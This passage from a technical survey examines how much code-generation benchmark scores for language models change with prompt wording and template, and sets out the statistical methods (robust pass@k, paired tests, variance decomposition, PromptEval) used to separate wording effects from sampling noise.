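The method fits these numbers to the observed answers. It then estimates each template's score from the real results where they exist and from the formula elsewhere. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it estimated how scores were distributed over 100 templates using as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. That is 2% of the grid, so predictions made up about 98% of each template's score.

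The saving depends on the assumption that a better template is better for every question. If a template helped with half the questions and harmed the other half, it would get a middling θ, and the formula would predict middling results throughout. This may have little effect on the estimate of the template's average, which is what PromptEval is meant to provide, but it would make the method poor at finding the particular tasks that a rewording breaks. For code, an evaluator could add terms for each style and each pairing of wording and style, but estimating them would require more programs. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't test the method on programming tasks.

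### Forty ways to ask for better code

RobuNFR, the study by Lin and colleagues that reworded requests for readable code, also covers design, reliability and performance. For each of the four qualities, the team wrote a seed prompt of the form "Consider [quality] and complete the following code" and had a language model turn it into ten wordings. They gave all 40 wordings to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, at temperature zero, on HumanEval and 427 MBPP problems. They also used versions of both benchmarks with about 100 tests per problem. For comparison, they gave the models ten wordings of the plain request, which mentions no quality.

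The table gives the average pass@1 on MBPP in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten wordings in brackets.

| Request | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.8 (0.5) | 74.4 (0.6) | 76.0 (0.3) | 72.4 (0.0) |
| Design | 67.7 (1.4) | 73.4 (1.1) | 70.9 (2.6) | 64.7 (5.5) |
| Readability | 68.8 (1.5) | 75.0 (0.9) | 73.4 (2.6) | 61.6 (7.8) |
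| Reliability | 42.9 (13.9) | 71.6 (0.9) | 69.3 (1.8) | 47.5 (4.2) |
| Performance | 66.6 (1.9) | 74.1 (0.7) | 72.0 (1.8) | 70.7 (2.4) |

Rewording the plain request barely changed the results. When the prompt also asked for a quality such as reliability, the wording mattered more for every model on this benchmark, though the increase was tiny for GPT-4o. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's results varied slightly less with the design wordings than with the plain ones. Lin and colleagues report a relative drop in pass@1 of up to 39%. The largest drop was for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the reliability prompts, where its score on the stricter version of MBPP fell from 52.9% to 32.0%.

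All ten reliability wordings are requests specifically for several kinds of error handling, for instance "Implement multiple exception handling strategies". In one failure, the task required the function to return `False` for impossible triangles, but the model added a check that raised an error for them, and the program failed its tests. Much of the drop may therefore come from a conflict between the added request and the task rather than from sensitivity to wording. The ten wordings also aren't fully equivalent, since "Investigate different methods of managing exceptions" is a vaguer instruction than the "Implement" example.

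Lin and colleagues also measured whether the code had the requested quality. They used Pylint, which checks Python code against a list of rules, to count design faults and breaches of convention per ten lines. They counted error-handling statements in the same way and timed the programs during the tests. On average, asking for a quality reduced design faults by 35% and breaches of convention by 24%. Except for running time, these measures generally varied more between wordings than with the plain request, so wording affects the style of the code as well as its correctness.

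One part of RobuNFR fully crosses wordings with workflows, using the same 40 wordings in both. The one-step workflow asks for a quality, such as good design or reliability, at the start, while the two-step workflow asks the model to improve a program it has already written. Averaged over six model versions, pass@1 on MBPP for the design requests was 69.5% in one step and 53.5% in two, but the two-step programs had fewer than half as many design faults. For reliability requests, pass@1 was higher in two steps (61.0%) than in one (58.0%). Neither workflow was better throughout, which a study of only one could not have shown.

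Each quality has its own ten wordings, so the results can't show whether, for example, "Focus on…" is generally a better opening than "Optimize for…". A crossed design would put each quality into the same ten sentence frames.

### Eighteen prompts per task

TaskEval, a framework by Tambon and colleagues, varies both the wording of prompts and the amount of information in them. For each task, GPT-4 wrote prompts at three levels of detail. The lowest level gives the inputs, the outputs and a general description. The middle level also explains in plain English how the benchmark's own solution works, and the highest adds variable names and helper functions. For a function that returns the unique elements of a list in sorted order, the lowest level gives only that description. The middle level describes converting the list to a set and back, and the highest includes `set(l)` and `sorted()`, which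 are nearly the whole solution.

GPT-4 then produced six rephrasings at each level, and two of the researchers checked the prompts by hand. The tasks were the 164 problems of HumanEval+ and 200 from ClassEval, a benchmark in which the model completes one method of a larger Python class. Five models, GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, were given 18 prompts per task and wrote five programs for each prompt. Each model wrote 90 programs per task, for a total of 163,800 across all models and tasks.

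The share of the 90 programs that pass is the model's score on the task. Tambon and colleagues analyse these scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. (PromptEval's formula comes from the same family.) Each model has an ability θ between 0 and 1, and each task has a difficulty δ between 0 and 1 and a discrimination a. If E is the expected score, then

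$$\frac{E}{1-E} = \left(\frac{\theta/(1-\theta)}{\delta/(1-\delta)}\right)^{a}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 0.5. Discrimination determines how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. For a task with difficulty δ = 0.3 and discrimination a = 0.5, a model of ability 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7. If a were 1, the model's expected score would be about 0.84.

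A negative value of a means that weaker models do better, which often points to a fault in the task. Tambon and colleagues inspected 12 such tasks that nearly all models failed and found problems in eight of the prompts. One prompt asked for a cosine function that calls a helper whose code the models couldn't see. The helper already converted degrees to radians. The stronger models tended to convert the angle too, which was reasonable but gave the wrong answer.

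The original prompts had made the database query look easier than it was, and the check for a sorted list look harder. Professional developers rated both tasks as moderately hard. Developers' ratings generally agreed poorly with the difficulty measured for the models, with a kappa of 0.21 on HumanEval+ and 0.14 on ClassEval. For example, one task is to replace spaces in a text with underscores, and runs of more than two spaces with a dash. Developers typically estimated that it would take five minutes, but its difficulty for the models was 0.96 because the models kept mixing up the two rules.

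These difficulties can't be attributed to wording, because the information in the prompts changes too. Tambon and colleagues removed the worked examples from every prompt, not just the database query's, reasoning that some examples show only a simple case while others reveal a special one. They acknowledge that this may make some tasks artificially hard. Twelve of the 18 prompts also add information by describing how the reference solution works, which may partly explain the sorted-list task's low difficulty. The models failed on that task's original prompt even though it included an example with three 2s in a row.

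Each level of information also has its own six rephrasings, so wording and information are not fully crossed. A study could still use such data to compare the spread within a level, which comes from phrasing and chance, with the differences between levels. TaskEval averages over both the spread within levels and the differences between them.

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Its prompts become progressively longer, from a basic request to one that also mentions structure, robustness and edge cases. In one of its Java experiments, pass@1 rose from 20.4% with the prompt that mentioned structure to 29.6% with the one that mentioned edge cases. The longer prompts contained more guidance, so the gain is not evidence about phrasing.

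### Changing the question instead

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, also use templates, but to change the task while keeping the wording the same, which is the reverse of a paraphrase test. Their benchmark, Turbulence, has 60 question templates with slots for numbers or short strings. One asks for the sum of all even integers in a list from one index to another. Filling its slots with 1 and 8 or with 3 and 5 gives two questions with different correct answers.

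Each template has a model solution and tests with matching slots. A script compares the generated program with the model solution on random inputs. Before the experiment, two experienced programmers solved one question from every template. Based on their answers, the team reworded ten of the 60 templates and corrected the tests of another ten.

The team filled each template in 100 ways and ran every question five times, at two temperatures, with 22 models. This produced 1,320,000 answers. They scored each template in three ways:

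- accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct
- correctness potential is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in five runs
- consistent correctness is the share that it solves all five times

Suppose that, over five runs, a model solves 60 of the 100 questions every time, 30 twice and 10 never. Its accuracy is 0.72, its correctness potential 0.9 and its consistent correctness 0.6. These three measures would work equally well for a paraphrase test, with 100 wordings of one task in place of the 100 questions.

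The best models got all 500 answers right on 27 of the 60 templates. On many others, they solved some questions but failed at least one in all five runs. For instance, when asked to count the submatrices (rectangular blocks of a grid of numbers) that contain a given number of integers, Llama-3.1-405B wrote five correct programs when the number was 107 and five wrong ones when it was 111. The paper prints one of the wrong programs, which counted only the non-zero entries.

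Honarvar and colleagues call this pattern inconsistent generalisation and suggest that it may show gaps in reasoning, but some of it could be chance. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question on every attempt would fail five times in a row on about 3 questions in 100, and the chance of at least one such failure among 100 questions is 96%. The template would then count as inconsistent generalisation even though all its questions were equally hard for the model. The case of 107 and 111 is harder to explain this way, but the researchers picked it from a very large set.

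Temperature also affects which category a template falls into. At its default temperature, GPT-4o had 26 templates on which it solved every question at least once but not every time. At temperature zero, that number fell to 10, and the number of perfect templates rose from 13 to 26. Temperature made little difference to accuracy for most models, but seven of the 22 became clearly more consistent at zero. Even at zero, the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

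Turbulence therefore measures whether a skill carries over to neighbouring tasks. It could complement a test of wording, since a model that has memorised the answer for one set of numbers may fail with another. But if an evaluator changed the numbers and the wording together, a drop in the score could come from either.

### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark appears to pair paraphrased instructions with code styles in full. The existing designs cover parts of the grid:

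| Design | Wording | Code style | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobuNFR | Ten wordings per quality | Requested in the prompt | No, each quality has its own wordings |
| TaskEval | Six rephrasings at each of three levels | Not varied | No |
| Turbulence | Fixed | Not varied | No, the task changes |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Persona and urgency | Not varied, only the output format | Yes, but without paraphrases |

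Several other studies vary both factors, but separately. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes docstrings and function names when the model writes a whole function, and changes format and syntax when the model completes a partly written one. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) treats changes to the code and changes to the description as separate research questions. Such studies can show which kind of change hurts performance more, but not whether a clumsy description hurts it more when the surrounding code is also hard to read.

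*COMPASS* (2025) gives its models four prompts that emphasise different goals and collects 64 programs for each model and problem. That is a large sample, but each goal has only one wording, so an apparent effect of the goal could be an effect of the wording. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) criticises earlier robustness studies for using only benchmarks with minimal descriptions and for treating every change to a prompt as potentially harmful, although some rewordings turn a failure into a success.

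The number of programs needed hardly explains the gap. Testing a model on HumanEval with five wordings, four styles and five runs would take 16,400 programs, fewer than the 23,640 that RobuNFR used for each model in a single workflow with 40 wordings. Checking the prompts is probably the larger obstacle. Five wordings of each description make 820 texts, and combining these with four styles makes 3,280 prompts.

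## How is sensitivity to wording measured and separated from chance?

Testing a model on several variants of each task gives an evaluator many scores to summarise instead of one. Researchers have proposed at least ten ways to do this, and the choice of method can change which of two models appears more sensitive to wording. Most of these methods also indicate some sensitivity even when wording has no effect, because a model's output is partly random.

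### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models take a benchmark in three wordings and two code styles, with these invented scores in percent:

| Wording | A, style 1 | A, style 2 | B, style 1 | B, style 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 | 61 | 61 |

Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be a model's scores on the m variants, $\bar{x}$ their average, and $x_0$ the score on the benchmark's original variant. The average, the best score, the worst score and the range (best minus worst) need no further definition. Three other measures are

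$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad Z = \frac{x_0 - \bar{x}}{\sigma}, \qquad G = \max_i \frac{x_i - x_0}{x_0}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, Z is the distance of the original from the average in standard deviations, and G is the largest gain over the original. Pan and colleagues use Z and G in their study of code benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues also use Z, which they call divergence. If the original variant is wording 1 in style 1, the two models compare as follows:

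| Measure | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | How well does the model do across these variants? | 62 | 62 |
| Best | How well does it do with the most favourable variant? | 70 | 63 |
| Worst | How badly can it do? | 54 | 61 |
| Range | How far apart are the extremes? | 16 | 2 |
| σ | How far from the average is a typical score? | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Z | Is the original variant typical? | 1.5 | 1.2 |
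| G | How much could a better prompt add? | 0% | 0% |

The range and σ clearly show that model A is more sensitive, but Z and G do not. Model B's original score is only one point above its average, yet its Z is 1.2 because B's scores are so close together. Pan and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues both treat a Z beyond 1 as substantial. In a normal distribution, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the average, so an original template no different from the others would pass this threshold about a third of the time. Pan and colleagues found a Z beyond 1 in 24% of their combinations of model and task, which gives no sign that the original templates were unusual.

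G is zero for both models because the original happens to be the best variant. If the original had been wording 3 in style 1, G would be 21% for A and 3% for B. Because G is a relative gain, it makes changes to low scores look large. A five-point rise counts as 100% from a score of 5 but 10% from a score of 50.

The best and worst scores depend on how many variants the evaluator tries, since a hundred wordings will usually include a worse one than ten would. Percentiles depend less on the number of variants. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median for typical performance, and the 5th percentile for users who know nothing about prompting.

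The order of the two models also depends on the wording. A leads in both styles with wording 1 and trails in both with wording 3. With wording 2, A leads in style 1 and trails in style 2. Each model therefore wins three of the six variants, and Kendall's W, which measures how well rankings agree, is 0. For two models that win a and b of the m variants, W equals ((a − b)/m)². If A had won five of the six, W would have been 0.44.

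W doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models' scores. If two models are equally good and neither reacts to wording, which one ranks first each time is due to chance, and W will be close to 0. A low W among closely matched models is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity.

### Passing every wording

If a rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its benchmark score stays the same, and none of the measures above will show the change. *ReCode* has three measures that work task by task.

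The evaluator writes s reworded prompts for each task, and the model generates n programs from each prompt. Let rc be the number of positions i, from 1 to n, at which the i-th program passes for all s prompts. Robust pass@k is then the ordinary pass@k formula with rc in place of the number of passing programs, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{RP}_s@k = \text{average of } \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-rc}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

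Robust drop is the share of the original score that disappears under this stricter rule:

$$\text{RD}_s@k = \frac{\text{pass@}k - \text{RP}_s@k}{\text{pass@}k}$$

When the model generates one program per prompt, robust relative change is the fraction of tasks for which at least one rewording changes the result of the original prompt, either from solved to failed or from failed to solved.

Here is an invented example with five tasks and three rewordings of each:

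| Task | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Passes all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | no |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | fail | no |
| 5 | pass | fail | fail | fail | no |

The original pass@1 is 4/5. Robust pass@1 is 2/5, so a user can rely on the model for two of the five tasks, whichever of these rewordings they choose. The robust drop is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8, or 50%. Results change on three tasks (2 and 5 for the worse, 4 for the better), so the robust relative change is 3/5. The average pass rate over all 15 reworded prompts is 60%, which makes the model look much more reliable than the robust pass rate does.

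Robust pass@k becomes stricter as s grows. *ReCode* recommends s = 5 as a compromise between computation and coverage. However, its summary figure for docstrings requires the model to pass all five versions of each of ten kinds of change, so a model may have to pass 50 prompts for a single task. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* also reports a more lenient version, in which passing three of the five is enough.

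Random output causes a more serious problem. Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time, whatever the wording. The chance that five independent programs all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the robust drop would be 59% even though wording has no effect on the model.

*ReCode* avoids most of this in its main results by always taking the most likely next piece of text (temperature zero). The multi-language study describes its approach in the same way but sets the temperature to 0.2, which leaves some randomness. Some of that study's rewriting rules also produce the same text several times, especially for short function names, so a model could fail the robustness test by chance on five identical prompts.

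### How much spread does chance produce?

Sampling noise is the variation between runs of the same prompt. Its size depends on how many tasks the model solves only some of the time. On a benchmark of 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, a model might always solve or always fail 124 tasks and have a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. The number of solved tasks would then have a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.2 tasks, which is 1.9 percentage points.

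Now the evaluator tries several templates that are all equally good. Even so, one of them will come out on top and another at the bottom. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected range is:

| Number of templates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected range, in standard deviations | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.73 | 5.02 |
| Expected range in this example, in points | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 9.7 |

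A range of six points over ten templates, with one run each, is about what chance predicts. Chance also inflates the largest gain. The best of 100 equally good templates should beat the average by 2.5 standard deviations, or 4.8 points in this example. If the true score is 50%, G will be almost 10% on average. For a related reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers who pick the best template to retest it on new samples.

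Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero still varied with details of the computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises evaluators not to adjust the temperature just to reduce variance.

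A control experiment can measure the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them is due to chance. For wording, an evaluator could run the original prompt ten times, label the runs as if they came from ten templates, and calculate the range, the robust drop or any other measure from them. The same measure, calculated on real rewordings, has to exceed that result to count as sensitivity to wording. This takes as much computation as the main experiment, but it doesn't require normally distributed errors, and it works for measures that have no simple formula for their noise.

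### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Running every template R times and averaging the scores reduces the noise by a factor of √R. In the example, five runs reduce the standard deviation from 1.9 points to 0.9, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores of ten equally good templates from 5.9 points to 2.7.

Repetition can't remove the luck involved in which tasks the benchmark contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to a fixed question, from data noise, which comes from using these questions instead of others. The two add up:

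$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\left[\text{E}(A \mid x)\right]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\left[\text{Var}(A \mid x)\right]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

Here A is the result on question x, and the inner average and variance are over repeated answers to that question. An evaluator can ignore data noise only if they care about these particular questions rather than how good a model is at programming.

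Comparing two sets of results task by task removes much of the data noise. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both sides, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. For models that solve about half of HumanEval, Wang gives the difference between two models that would reach significance at the 5% level:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
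| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

Combining pairing and averaging reduces noise far more than either does alone. Pairing removes much of the data noise, and averaging then reduces the prediction noise, which makes up most of what remains. Wang found this pattern on most benchmarks. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, data noise was about a sixth as large as prediction noise.

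The same method works for two wordings given to one model. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model solves 50 with both wordings, 16 only with the first, 4 only with the second, and 30 with neither. The scores are 66% and 54%. Treating them as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of 6.9 points, so the gap of 12 points is 1.7 standard errors and could be luck. The paired calculation uses the 20 tasks whose results differ:

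$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.04 - 0.12^2}{100}} = 0.043$$

The gap is now 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the evaluator chose the two wordings in advance. That condition matters because the most different pair out of ten equally good wordings will often look significant.

A related mistake is to treat every result as independent. A hundred tasks in ten wordings give 1,000 results, but a task that is too hard in one wording is probably too hard in most of them. If the results for a task have a correlation of 0.8 across wordings, the 1,000 results contain about as much information about the average score as 122 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the correlation would be too small by a factor of almost three. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this by resampling whole questions, each with all its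 paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty.

### Dividing up the variance

Wang counts prompt formatting as a source of prediction noise. That is sensible when comparing models, but a study of wording needs to separate the effect of the prompt from the randomness of the output. Analysis of variance does this by splitting total variation into parts.

In the example with two models, model A's score drops six points with each step from one wording to the next in both styles, and four points from style 1 to style 2 in every wording. If A's score for wording 3 in style 2 were 42 instead of 54, the separate effects of wording and style would still predict 54, so there would be an interaction of −12 points.

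The overall average is now 60, and the squared distances of the six scores from it add up to 480. The averages for the three wordings are 68, 62 and 50, and each covers two scores, so wording accounts for 2 × (8² + 2² + 10²) = 336. The averages for the two styles are 64 and 56, and each covers three scores, so style accounts for 3 × (4² + 4²) = 96, which leaves 48 for the interaction between wording and style.

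| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 336 | 70% |
| Style | 96 | 20% |
| Interaction | 48 | 10% |

With only one score in each cell, nobody can tell whether the last 10% is a real interaction or luck. Repeated runs solve this by showing how much scores vary when nothing changes. Suppose an evaluator runs each of ten templates five times on the whole benchmark. The ten averages have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and runs of the same template have a standard deviation of 1.9. The F statistic compares the two:

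$$F = \frac{5 \times 2.0^2}{1.9^2} \approx 5.5$$

If the templates were equally good, F would be around 1 and exceed 2.1 only about one time in twenty. The evaluator can also subtract the noise that remains in the averages, which leaves a variance of 2.0² − 1.9²/5, or about 3.3. The true standard deviation between templates is therefore about 1.8 points.

Pan and colleagues used this method to check whether their templates still mattered when the models' output was very random. Ten models predicted the output of short Python programs at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, with five repeats at each. The F statistic for the template was at least 56 for every model, so its effect was clearly not just noise. The interaction between template and temperature was much smaller.

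They also conclude that temperature had more influence than the template, because its F values were higher. This doesn't follow, since F also depends on the number of runs in each average. If the analysis included all 100 of the study's templates, each template's average covers 25 runs and each temperature's average covers 500. Equal variance would then make F twenty times as large for temperature as for the template. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, F was only about six times as large (26,664 for temperature and 4,325 for the template), so the variance between templates was about three times the variance between temperatures.

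Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of these individual results, rather than of benchmark scores, into two parts. The first part comes from differences between questions, and the second from changes in the result when the same question appears in a different form. They define brittleness as the second part divided by the total variance.

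They ran each prompt only once, so their second part includes sampling noise, which is why they call it an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in every form, its measured brittleness would be about 90% with ten forms per question, even though the form had no effect. Brittleness also depends on the benchmark. If all the questions are about equally hard, the variance between them is small and the prompt's share of the total variance rises.

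### What more tasks, wordings or runs buy

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, uses generalizability theory for such choices. This branch of statistics estimates how well a score obtained under some conditions predicts scores under other, equally acceptable conditions. For instance, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

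Messing builds on the same theory. For one model at one temperature, a simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{TW}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NVR}$$

N, V and R are the numbers of tasks, wordings and runs. The four variances in the numerators are those between tasks, between wordings, from the interaction of task and wording, and from noise between runs. Adding tasks shrinks every term except the wording term, adding wordings shrinks every term except the task term, and adding runs shrinks only the noise term.

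Take the invented values 0.15, 0.0009, 0.03 and 0.06, where 0.0009 means that wordings differ with a standard deviation of three points. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 programs has these options, with the smallest possible test in the first row for comparison:

| Tasks | Wordings | Runs | Programs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.3 points |
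| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |

Running each prompt ten times barely reduces the standard error. Adding tasks reduces it most, but with a single wording it cannot fall below three points, however many tasks there are. With 1,000 tasks in one wording, the usual calculation would understate the standard error as 1.5 points instead of 3.4, because the data include no results from other wordings.

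If the question is whether two particular wordings differ on these 100 tasks, the best choice is instead to run each prompt repeatedly. The tasks and wordings are then fixed, so only the noise between runs matters. Running each prompt ten times rather than once reduces the standard error of the difference from 3.5 points to 1.1.

An evaluator needs many wordings to measure sensitivity itself, because the standard deviation of scores between wordings is very imprecise when estimated from only a few. If scores are normally distributed across wordings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate with four wordings, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and from 0.9 to 1.2 times with a hundred.

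Messing tested this kind of planning on MMLU, with 200 questions and four wordings. One strategy ran each question three times in a single wording. Another ran each question once, which left money for more questions. The third used a pilot of 30 questions to estimate the variances. Based on those estimates, it added new questions until none were left and then added new wordings.

Running everything three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the planned strategy's. The one-wording strategy did well until it ran out of questions, after which a larger budget could not reduce its error. At the larger budgets, the planned strategy had about half the error of the one-wording strategy.

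Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in that test, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. This is weak evidence about code, because the test used multiple-choice questions, whereas paraphrasing a coding task might change the program that the model writes. For this reason, Messing recommends a small pilot on the actual task. For agents, Messing treats the whole harness (the system prompt, the tools and the loop that runs the model) as part of the prompt, so a study of wording alone has to keep the harness fixed.

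### Estimating the distribution with PromptEval

A hundred templates would give a good picture of how scores are distributed, but running them all is expensive. PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues that predicts missing results from a template's quality θ and a question's difficulty β, is designed for this case. It has four steps:

1. Choose a small set of pairs of template and question, spread evenly over both, and run them.
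2. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining its real results with predictions for the questions it didn't get.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other percentile.

In the third step, if template i has real results for a share $\lambda_i$ of the questions, its estimated score is

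$$\hat{S}_i = \lambda_i \times (\text{observed share correct}) + (1-\lambda_i) \times (\text{average predicted chance on the rest})$$

With 200 evaluations and 100 templates, each template gets only two answers. A simple average of these can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the templates would seem to differ greatly. PromptEval does better because it also uses answers from other templates to estimate how difficult each question is. Two answers are still too few to estimate a separate θ for each template well, so the stronger versions calculate θ from features of the template's text. These features are either an embedding reduced to 25 numbers or simple properties such as the number of colons and line breaks. Answers from one template then also help estimate θ for templates with similar features.

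Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and on the results that Mizrahi and colleagues had published for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. Complete results were available for all three, so they could sample 200 to 1,600 evaluations per task and compare the estimated distribution with the true one. Even the simplest version of the method was much more accurate than averaging the observed answers, and versions with text features were usually better still. They could estimate the median well from 200 evaluations, about 1% of the full grid for a BIG-bench Hard task. The 5th and 95th percentiles, which matter most for judging sensitivity, usually needed more evaluations.

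The method's advantage over simple averaging shrank when only a fifth of the templates were used, which left 20 for MMLU. A code benchmark with five or ten wordings would probably gain little from it. The evaluator also has to supply the templates, and the estimated distribution describes only that set. The estimated percentiles are mathematically guaranteed to approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the guarantee assumes that the formula for the chance of a correct answer is right.

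The basic version requires each result to be right or wrong. An evaluator who generates several programs per prompt instead gets a pass rate between 0 and 1. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest either using a different probability model for such scores or applying a cutoff that turns them into passes and failures. A cutoff is easier to apply, but it would hide a drop in a task's pass rate from 0.9 to 0.6 after rewording if both rates count as passes.

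Messing's later method uses a pilot to decide whether the next call should go to a new task, a new wording or a repeat. It doesn't predict missing results. It gives a standard error for the average score but, unlike PromptEval, no percentiles. PromptEval has no separate term for noise between runs.

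## How far do scores and rankings move when only the prompt template changes?

Changing a benchmark's template leaves every task description unchanged, so a change in the score can't come from a paraphrase dropping a detail. Pan and colleagues tested 100 templates for each of eight benchmark tasks on ten open models of 6.7 to 34 billion parameters.

None of the eight tasks involves writing a program from a description. In two tasks, from CRUXEval, the model predicts an input or an output of a short Python function. In four, from TestEval, it writes tests for a given Python program. The last two, from CoderUJB, are in Java. In one, the model judges whether a function has a defect, and in the other it writes a test based on a bug report. Pan and colleagues left out HumanEval and MBPP because their prompts are so simple that there is little to change. Evidence about writing programs has to come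 from other studies, which mostly changed the format or the system prompt.

### A template as a tree

Pan and colleagues took each benchmark's own template and divided it by hand into a syntax tree, which records how the pieces of a text fit together. The tree has four kinds of part, and five operations can change them:

| Part | Example | Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "You are given a Python function" | Paraphrase the text | "You will be given a Python function" |
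| Tag, the name of a section | `ANS` | Paraphrase the tag | `Result` |
| Tag | `Result` | Change upper or lower case | `RESULT` |
| Format, the symbols around a tag | `[RESULT]` | Change the symbols | `### RESULT` |
| Delimiter, which separates sections | a line break | Change the separator | a line of three backticks |

No operation adds or removes a part, so every new template has the same sections in the same order.

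A script picked a template at random from a pool that at first held only the original. It then picked an operation and prompted GPT-4o for the details, such as the new name for a tag. The script added each accepted result to the pool, where it could be picked for further changes, until there were 100 templates. On average, a template had gone through about four or five operations.

Changing one part of a template can make it contradict another. For example, the text may still tell the model to put its answer in `[ANS]` tags after the tag has changed to `RESULT`. Pan and colleagues wrote rules for each template to detect such conflicts, and GPT-4o then repaired the affected parts.

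A filter also used embeddings to compare the meaning of each passage before and after paraphrasing, and rejected the change if their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was below 0.85. Because the filter checked each step separately, two paraphrases in a row that each scored 0.85 could, in the worst case, leave a similarity of about 0.45 to the original. It also skipped passages of ten words or fewer. The team's own reading of all the paraphrases, after which they kept every template, is therefore the better safeguard.

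### How large were the changes?

Pan and colleagues' first main result is that the original template's score was more than one standard deviation from the average in 24% of the 80 combinations of model and task. Chance alone predicts about 32%, so this result is no evidence of large changes. CodeLlama-13B's score was not more than one standard deviation from the average on any of the eight tasks.

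The second figure is the gain from the best of the 100 templates over the original. The paper reports a gain above 10% in 39% of the combinations, and 30 of the 80 values it prints are above 10%. Nine of those 30 come from defect detection. Another 11 come from two models, Mistral-7B and CodeGemma-7B, which more than doubled their scores on one of the test-writing tasks. In the other 56 combinations, only ten gains exceed 10%, and the median gain is 3.1%, or about one and a half points on a score of 50.

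Even these gains are biased upward, because each is the best of 99 attempts to beat the original. Defect detection shows how large this bias can be. The task has two possible answers, and Pan and colleagues used 100 functions. A model that guessed would therefore score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five points. The best of 100 sets of guesses would score about 62.5%, a gain of roughly 26% over a typical original. The ten models' actual gains on this task average 29%.

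The individual accuracies the paper gives for defect detection all lie between 42% and 58%, which also looks like guessing. The models ran at a low temperature, so they would mostly have repeated their answers if given the same prompt again. But when a model can't tell whether a function is faulty, a small change to the template may be enough to change its answer. This is a form of prompt sensitivity, though it reflects how hard the task was for these models more than how well they understood instructions.

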